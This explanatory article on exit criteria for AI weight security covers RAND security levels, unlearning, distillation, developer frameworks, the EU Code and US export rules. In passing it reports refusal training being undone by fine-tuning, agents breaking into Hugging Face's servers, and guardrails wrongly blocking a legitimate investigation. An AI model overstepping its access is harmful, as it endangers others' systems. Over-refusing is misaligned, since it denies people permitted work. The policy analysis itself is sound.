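# When AI model weights can leave security controls after unlearning, distillation or other modification

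## Why model weights are protected, and what would have to change

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Together with the model's code, the weights are enough to run the model and train it further, so developers of the most capable models keep them behind security controls. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, recommends encrypting the weights, storing them on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access to authorised staff.

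Most writing on weight security covers when controls should begin and how strong they should be, and less of it covers when they may end. But circumstances change after a model is trained. Its developer may remove a dangerous ability, a competitor may publish a better model, or repeated modification may leave it with little in common with the original model. An exit criterion is a condition that, once met, allows weights to move to weaker controls or to none. The reasons for the controls determine what an exit criterion has to establish.

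### What a copy gives its holder

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter and log them and shut out people who misuse the service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, misuse it could detect partly because it oversees the system those models run on.

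Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's filters and logs. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which the holder can undo with further training. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) has a version with the refusals removed. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for such versions.

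Theft also saves the thief nearly all the expense of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A competitor would need computing power, data and training methods to reproduce the weights, but it can use stolen weights with only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which it might be able to infer from the weights. The more recent *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the saving has if anything grown.

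Weights are easier to guard than a developer's technical knowledge. They take up terabytes, and few people who work with a model need to read the raw numbers, so a company can keep them in a few places and monitor what leaves. An architecture is harder to contain because an engineer can remember it. Research know-how is harder still because, according to a later RAND report on algorithmic insights, it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

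Nobody can recall weights after release. Hosting sites can take down a listing, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private machines and turn up elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot make every holder install a repair. A leak is just as permanent. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented outright theft as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance because an intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so, as SecurityWeek notes, the owner may never find out.

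### Fine-tuning, unlearning and distillation

Fine-tuning is training a finished model on additional data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. A legal publisher might fine-tune a model to draft contracts. Someone else could use the same procedure to undo a developer's safety training.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen capability or area of knowledge, such as how to handle dangerous pathogens, while keeping the rest. It is the most direct way to make a protected model safe to release, though experiments have shown that later training can restore some of what unlearning removed.

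Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that disputes arise when a company distills another company's model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said in September that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Capabilities can therefore spread without anyone copying the weights, which limits what any control on weights can achieve.

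Each of these procedures produces a derivative model and leaves the original intact, with all its capabilities. A developer that releases the derivative therefore still has to protect the original.

### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, introduced the security scale commonly used in the field. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

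| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
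| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

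SL5 is much more demanding than SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, describes the SL5 adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and the task force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

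The scale leaves developers to decide which level each model belongs at, which they do in their own frameworks, mostly by capability thresholds. RAND excluded from its study any model whose weights are not critical to secure, and named danger to public safety as one reason for considering them critical. It added that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. These two remarks suggest the beginnings of a rule for when weights can leave security controls, because they tie protection to facts about the model and its surroundings that can change.

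### What protection costs

Security costs the most at the top of the scale, Security Level 5 (SL5). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, and doubts that the market will fund them, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise and falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for heavy security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI Security Priorities* after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts, and want public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

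However, any one old model adds little to this cost. A developer that already runs a secure facility for its newest system can keep an older one there for not much more than the price of storage, provided nobody wants to use it. The cost becomes serious when people want to use the older model.

Protecting the weights slows the company's own researchers. Under the draft SL5 standard, every system with direct access to the weights sits in an isolated enclave within a single building and runs only tested, signed code. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule. At lower security levels, some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. Security can also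 take staff from other work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed source as saying that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that protection against states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worth it. He rejects that view, at least for weights, which he considers a good target for protection.

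Protecting model weights denies outsiders the benefits of access to them. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let people adapt models to minority languages and run them on private machines without giving sensitive data to a third party, and let researchers study models they could never afford to train. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News describes an incident that partly supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the broader claim that open weights make safeguards easier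 to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

### Grounds for ending controls, and what may follow

No single law or company framework appears to list all the grounds for ending controls. The partial rules that exist can be grouped into three grounds, each requiring a different kind of proof.

A developer may claim that the model no longer has the dangerous capability. Testers can try to refute this claim by attempting to restore the capability. Their result depends on their attack budget, meaning the data, computation, skill and number of attempts available to them.

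Alternatively, the developer may argue that the weights no longer attract thieves or misusers, which can happen without any change to the model if its surroundings have changed. This argument is usually judged by marginal risk, the amount that a release would add to the risk existing models and other technologies already pose. Thieves and misusers need to be assessed separately, because a model two generations old may be worthless to a commercial rival and still be the best help available to someone planning an attack. Bengio and colleagues also point out that judging releases by marginal risk can miss a substantial increase that builds up over a series of releases, each adding only a little.

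The remaining argument for lifting controls is that modification has produced a different model, so rules written for the original no longer cover it. Researchers are developing methods to infer whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another, but these methods don't show whether the new model is dangerous. A student model may share no weights with its teacher yet have learned the ability that made the teacher worth guarding. A model that has truly lost its knowledge of pathogens may be the same model by any ordinary standard, and may still be worth stealing for its programming ability.

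Whichever ground a developer relies on, it could move the weights to a lower security tier, say from SL4 to SL3, instead of publishing them. The developer would accept that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the weights, but would still keep out criminal gangs. Justifying this move requires evidence about a limited set of attackers. Open release requires much more evidence because it permanently gives the weights to everyone, whatever their attack budget.

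Deletion is the third possible outcome. It requires proof that every copy of the weights is gone, but not that a capability has disappeared. Accounting for every copy can be difficult, and RAND lists forgotten and less secure copies among the routes attackers use. Deletion is also irreversible, but the harm is that the owner and researchers lose a useful model, not that something dangerous enters circulation.

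### The asymmetry of error

A developer deciding whether to lift security controls can make two mistakes. It can keep them on a model that has become harmless, which wastes security spending, slows research and restricts access until the developer notices and lifts them. Or it can lift them from a model that is still dangerous. Publishing the weights makes that mistake permanent. A developer that has only moved the weights to a lower security tier can move them back, but it can't retrieve a copy that someone stole in the meantime.

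A simple calculation shows how far this asymmetry reaches. Suppose that one more year of controls costs *c*, counting forgone benefits as well as money. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous capability survives, *H* the harm that release would then cause, and *d* the chance that a further year of testing would expose a surviving capability. Leaving false alarms aside, the extra year is worth its cost as long as

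*c* < *d* × *p* × *H*.

If the capability has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and tests would catch it half the time, waiting another year is worthwhile when the harm *H* exceeds forty times the year's cost. Capabilities that could contribute to mass casualties easily meet that condition. But if no available test can tell removal from concealment, *d* is close to zero and another year of testing has almost no benefit. The developer must then accept the risk, keep the controls indefinitely or delete the weights, unless the spread of comparable public models reduces *H* in the meantime.

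A model that is safe to release now can also become unsafe later. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the engineering skill needed to modify a model is a fragile barrier because AI agents are becoming able to do that work. A test at release measures the model's resistance to current attackers, but the published copy will also face later ones.

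Keeping weights under security controls also carries risk, because each further attempt to steal them adds to the chance that one succeeds. A developer that keeps a dangerous model at SL2 because it cannot prove the model harmless delays publication but does not protect the weights from a determined criminal group. If the model has no remaining use, deleting the weights is safer than keeping them at SL2.

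## Capability thresholds in developers' security rules

Developers decide how closely to guard a model mainly by testing what it can do. They list a few dangerous abilities, set a capability threshold for each (the level of ability at which stronger protection must begin) and compare new models with those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published frameworks of this kind, which explain at length how a model comes under protection but give much less detail on how it might leave. The thresholds seem to imply an exit criterion, since a model that loses the capability should no longer need the security required because of it.

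### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic describes its own plan and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
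|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | "ASL-3" protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, across more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Regular reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Internal restrictions, code review and monitoring |
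| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) combines filters on what users can obtain from a model with security for its weights. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined its plans for the security measures. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Decoy weights would help expose intruders. In May 2025, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing the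 filters than through theft of the weights.

Anthropic's firm commitments on weight security include only one step, from a weaker level up to ASL-3. If a model lost the ability to help with novel weapons but could still help with known ones, the company's plan would keep its weights at the same security level. Only the industry-wide recommendation would allow a reduction, from about SL4 to a lower level.

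The policy has no clause for lowering the protection of a particular model. Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This promise concerns models that have the capability, so it would presumably not cover a model that had truly lost it, but Anthropic does not explain how to establish the loss. The policy is more flexible about the measures described in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic will either keep to those measures or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and it should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It could therefore weaken the security of a modified model and report the change afterwards.

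Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover models in public use and internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already reported. A model that Anthropic has withdrawn but still stores can therefore drop out of the reports, even though its weights would be as useful to a thief as before. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in 2025, was clearer about stored models because it set conditions for when the company could "deploy or store" a model.

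Anthropic has relaxed its requirements before by amending the rules, without needing evidence that a model had become less capable. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation attacks from the ASL-2 standard, reasoning that models at that level had not reached harmful thresholds. It also decided that early abilities to replicate autonomously would trigger further testing instead of ASL-3. In 2025 it narrowed ASL-3 in the same way.

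Anthropic may be gaining a less visible way to lower a model's security. In late 2026 it postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company that stores some models more securely than others can move one to a less secure cluster without declaring that the model has crossed back below any capability threshold.

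### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version by August.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, which OpenAI applies separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a High model before deploying it and a Critical one during development. A model with High capability in biology or chemistry requires security controls, and also safeguards against misuse if outsiders will use it.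 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the framework, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

That gap began to matter in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.

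OpenAI has a general power to re-evaluate an earlier assessment when new data appear. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides. Re-evaluation could raise or lower a model's classification, so OpenAI could in principle lower it after unlearning. But the general power does not specify how much evidence would justify the lower classification.

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tied the security of model weights to a model's "pre-mitigation" risk, meaning its risk before safeguards. This was sensible, since safeguards offer little protection after a theft, but the rule is hard to apply to unlearning. The result would depend on how OpenAI classified the procedure, and only indirectly on whether the dangerous knowledge was gone. If unlearning counted as a safeguard, the pre-mitigation risk would never fall and the security requirement would never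 end, whereas if it counted as a change to the model itself, the risk would fall as soon as the model did badly enough on a test.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its thresholds directly to RAND's scale. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. For AI research, it recommends SL3 once a model can greatly accelerate the work and SL4 once a model can automate it. Under these recommendations, a modified model that could no longer automate AI research but remained dangerous in cybersecurity could move from SL4 to SL2. Google DeepMind allows for revising the recommendations as it learns more about the risks, but this does not amount to a procedure for moving an individual model to a lower level.

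Meta came closest to a rule for release in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta rates its risk as high, limits access to a core research team, protects the model against hacking, and works to reduce the risk to moderate. It may then release the model. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta rates its risk as critical and stops development.

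Meta published these rules while it was making its main models freely downloadable, so "release" could mean giving everyone the weights. The rules therefore give weights an explicit route out of security controls, but that route is only as sound as the measures that lower a model's rating. A moderate rating that depended on refusal training would not justify publishing the weights, because the rating has to hold even after someone deliberately retrains the model.

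### Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the small models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-sized model, under ASL-3 in late September 2025. In October it released Claude Haiku 4.5, a model of the same generation, under the weaker ASL-2. The Haiku 4.5 *System Card* (2025) places the model in Anthropic's "small, fast model class" and also covers its potential use in producing dangerous weapons.

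Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could use ASL-2 for a model of any size if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and it assessed Haiku 4.5 separately from a larger model in the same family. Two models from one company, with similar names and release dates, can therefore have quite different security.

Haiku 4.5's ASL-2 classification is a weak precedent for a developer that wants to lower the security of an unlearned model. Haiku 4.5 qualified without having to lose a capability, so its testers were not assessing whether a removal had worked. Testers of an unlearned model know that it once had the knowledge and have to check whether some of it remains.

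Anthropic's treatment of small models has since become stricter. It launched Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 with the same biology safeguards as Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its label for the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons, and applies ASL-3 protections to Opus 5. It judged that Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up experts' work.

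The matching biology safeguards on Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 suggest that small models no longer get lighter treatment in biology. They do not prove that Anthropic stores Haiku 5.5's weights as securely as Opus 5's, because the safeguards users encounter are separate from server security. If a threshold stays fixed while models improve, more models in each new generation will reach it, including cheap ones.

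### Ruling a capability out and failing to rule it in

A developer can put a model under strong protection without anyone showing that it is dangerous. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic deployed Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out, in testing that year, that the model would give significant help with weapons. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in June 2025, when, by its own account, it added security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

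This kind of precaution makes it harder for a model to leave security controls than to enter them. Suppose a test scores dangerous biological ability from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50 and a possible error of 15 points either way. A model scoring 80 is above the threshold, and a model scoring 20 is below it. A model scoring 40 could be anywhere between 25 and 55, so a cautious developer protects it because the test can't show which side of the threshold it is on.

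If the developer then uses unlearning and the score falls to 30, the true figure is at most 45, allowing for the same error. That is below the threshold of 50, but if an attacker could restore 10 points through further training, the worst case is 55 and the model has to stay protected. It would need to score below 25 to leave protection. A new model that had not undergone unlearning could score 30 and never come under protection.

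Doubt about whether a model crosses a capability threshold is enough to place it under security controls, so the developer must resolve that doubt before lifting them. Repeating the original test may not help, because the main uncertainty is now which capabilities a determined attacker could restore, rather than random error. The developer needs a different kind of test or a removal method that leaves less to restore.

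It has also become harder to rule out that an unmodified model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic's assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

Developers do not apply the same caution at every threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1, the version for general use, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic was more confident in this finding than in the one on Opus 4, and its remaining doubt did not trigger the next level. An exit rule would have to specify how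 much doubt is acceptable. If Anthropic accepted as much doubt as it did for Mythos 5.1, more modified models would qualify for weaker security than under the standard it used for Opus 4.

### Clearing one domain at a time

Developers set separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and a model must meet the security requirements for every threshold it reaches. If a model's abilities in three domains call for SL2, SL3 and SL4, it needs SL4, and removing the ability that calls for SL2 doesn't change that. Unlearning biology would therefore release a model from security controls only if its biology abilities were the sole reason for them.

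Haiku 5.5 shows how uneven a model's profile can be across domains. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off completed 3.3 per cent of challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, against 46.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave the small model lighter cyber safeguards than its other recent models, but did not make the same allowance in biology. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that it was still the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for certain high-risk cyber requests.

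The domains also differ between companies. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's main categories, so a model that OpenAI had cleared in biology could remain under security controls because of its hacking ability. Anthropic tests for cyber capability and restricts how users can apply it, but cybersecurity is not among the four thresholds in its policy. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models Anthropic had released. If unlearning removed their biological knowledge, the policy's weapons thresholds would no longer apply, but their weights would still be extremely useful to a hacker.

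Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Because both versions use the same weights, the stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1 cannot justify storing its weights less securely.

AI research fits the scheme least well, because Anthropic's threshold partly concerns the pace of the company's research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called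 this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. But no test of one set of weights can show that a company's research has slowed down. An exit rule for this domain would have to be based on how much the model contributes to the acceleration and what a thief could do with it.

### Judgement against fixed numbers

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, and specified that testers should use 1 per cent of computing power to draw out the model's full ability. After a year, the company found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It dropped both figures in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its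 board to approve them in advance.

Later experience gives this argument some support. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A precise figure for a poorly understood danger can create false confidence. Anthropic also acknowledges that relying on arguments instead has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

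Critics reply that flexibility lets companies weaken promises that become inconvenient. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces several complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that the 2026 rewrite abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing decisions that required sacrifices, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos. These are evidence of good faith, but outsiders cannot use them to check the next decision. The critical post on OpenAI's framework makes the related complaint that the framework barely describes the tests themselves.

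Experts can also disagree about the same models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's assessment of its July 2026 models with access to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Whether a model is dangerous is a separate question from whether it has crossed a threshold, and a developer could treat a favourable answer to one as if it settled the other.

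There is a stronger case for relying on a developer's judgement when placing a model under security controls than when removing them. A developer that classifies a doubtful model as safe saves money and may gain a product, so its judgement deserves more suspicion when it wants to remove controls. But a fixed pass mark also has a weakness, because unlearning is a form of training and a developer can continue it until the model fails the published questions on pathogens. The score is informative only if the testers also use questions and attacks for which the developer did not prepare the model.

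## Comparison with models anyone can download

A capability threshold compares a model with a fixed level of danger, but a developer can instead compare it with models the public already has. If anyone can download a better model, a thief gains little by stealing a weaker one, and guarding it seems pointless. Under this relative criterion, a model can leave security controls with its weights unchanged once someone else publishes a stronger one.

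The idea appears in two official documents. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which is still in use, contains a short exemption. A US export rule from January 2025 contained a more elaborate version, but the government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026.

### The exemption in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. Following the code helps a company show that it meets the Act's requirements, but is not conclusive proof.

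Commitment 6 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, requires companies that sign the Code to protect their models well enough to keep the risks of theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. For any other model, the duty continues until its weights are publicly available or the company has securely deleted them.

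Unusually, Commitment 6 states when protection ends. But a company cannot easily escape the duty to protect its weights by publishing them, because Commitment 4 requires it to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market.

The Code does not specify who has to publish the weights. If an intruder posted a stolen model online, its developer would apparently no longer have to secure it, and other companies could claim the exemption for any weaker model of their own. This makes some sense, since security cannot bring the copies back. But it also means that one company's security failure could end its competitors' duty to protect the weights of those weaker models.

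The exemption fits modified models poorly because it refers to capabilities in general, not just dangerous ones. Suppose a developer completely removes the knowledge of weapons from a model, but the model is still better at programming than anything public. It does not seem inferior to any downloadable model, so it would not qualify, even if weapons were the main reason for guarding it. The developer could still argue for lighter security, because the Code requires only an "adequate" level of protection. An unmodified model that still had the knowledge of weapons would become exempt as soon as someone published a better model.

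### The floating threshold in the US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, tried to quantify the comparison in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to its list of controlled technologies to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences elsewhere.

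Published weights were outside the control. So were the weights of some closed models, through an exclusion that depended on the best model available to the public. To apply it, an exporter needed to know how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods, with capability judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If that number is *N*, a closed model trained with fewer than *N* operations needed no licence. Since models below 10²⁶ operations needed none anyway, the effective threshold was

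*T* = max(10²⁶, *N*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by arguing that anyone who wanted to misuse advanced AI would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download. An exporter could ask the bureau to classify its model, or classify the model itself, relying on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

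The rule also stated that *N* should not fall as training methods improved, so exporters would have been certain that a model, once free of the control, would stay free. But this guarantee also covered future models. Suppose *N* is 4 × 10²⁶ operations and published methods become three times as efficient over the following year. A company could then use 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would previously have taken almost 1.2 × 10²⁷. The company could export this model without a licence, even though it might be much better than anything public.

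Secret training methods could have the same effect immediately. The bureau noted that developers of closed models had proprietary techniques that produced more capability from the same computation. A model trained with fewer than *N* operations could therefore be more capable than the best public one, even though the bureau described the exclusion as applying to less powerful models.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, it had not rescinded the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

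Commerce formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091 and a related provision for weights produced abroad with American technology. The new controls cover chips and remote access to computing power. The floating threshold no longer exists, but Commerce can still use its general export powers against a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

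### How far open-weight models lag

Under a relative criterion, how soon a closed model could leave security controls depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Recent estimates range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

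Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* cites two assessments by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly eight months behind the most advanced models. In July it judged another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.6, which Mondaq describes as about six months older. Opus 4.6 was released in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, only a little over four months apart, so some of the spread in these estimates may come from how evaluators count the lag.

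The lag also varies between tasks. Mondaq reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was then little more than a month old, and Moonshot had promised to publish K3's full weights by the end of July. The gap on that leaderboard had closed within weeks, while estimates of the lag in overall capability were still in months.

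If the lag stays at four to eight months, most closed models will be worse on average than a downloadable one within a year of release. A developer would then need strict security only for its newest models. But the weights need protection for longer than the lag, because they exist before release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch and an open-weight model matches it six months after launch, the weights need protection for nine months.

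The estimates describe past releases, and the next one may take longer. Developers of open-weight models could decide to keep their best work private, or a government could stop them from publishing it. Commitment 6 requires the stronger model to be available for download already, so a developer could not relax its security after eight months just because a public equivalent is usually available by then.

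Even a short lag may be useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that staged diffusion would give governments and companies time to understand each generation of models and develop protective measures before its weights spread worldwide. It set some countries' chip allowances at roughly what a developer would have needed to train the leading models of 12 months earlier. A lag of four to eight months gives defenders less time than that 12-month gap.

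### The falling cost of re-creating a capability

Weights may also lose their value to thieves because a similar model has become cheap to train. A developer could therefore propose ending security controls once re-creating the model costs less than a fixed sum, even if no one has published an equivalent.

Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and that the developer wants to wait until the same capability costs $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

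*t* = log 100 / log *r*.

| Fall in cost each year | Cost after one year | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | $17 million | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | $1.7 million | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate is close to an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. A hundredfold fall would take 2.8 years if the computation halved every five months and 7.8 years if it halved every 14. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than halving every five months.

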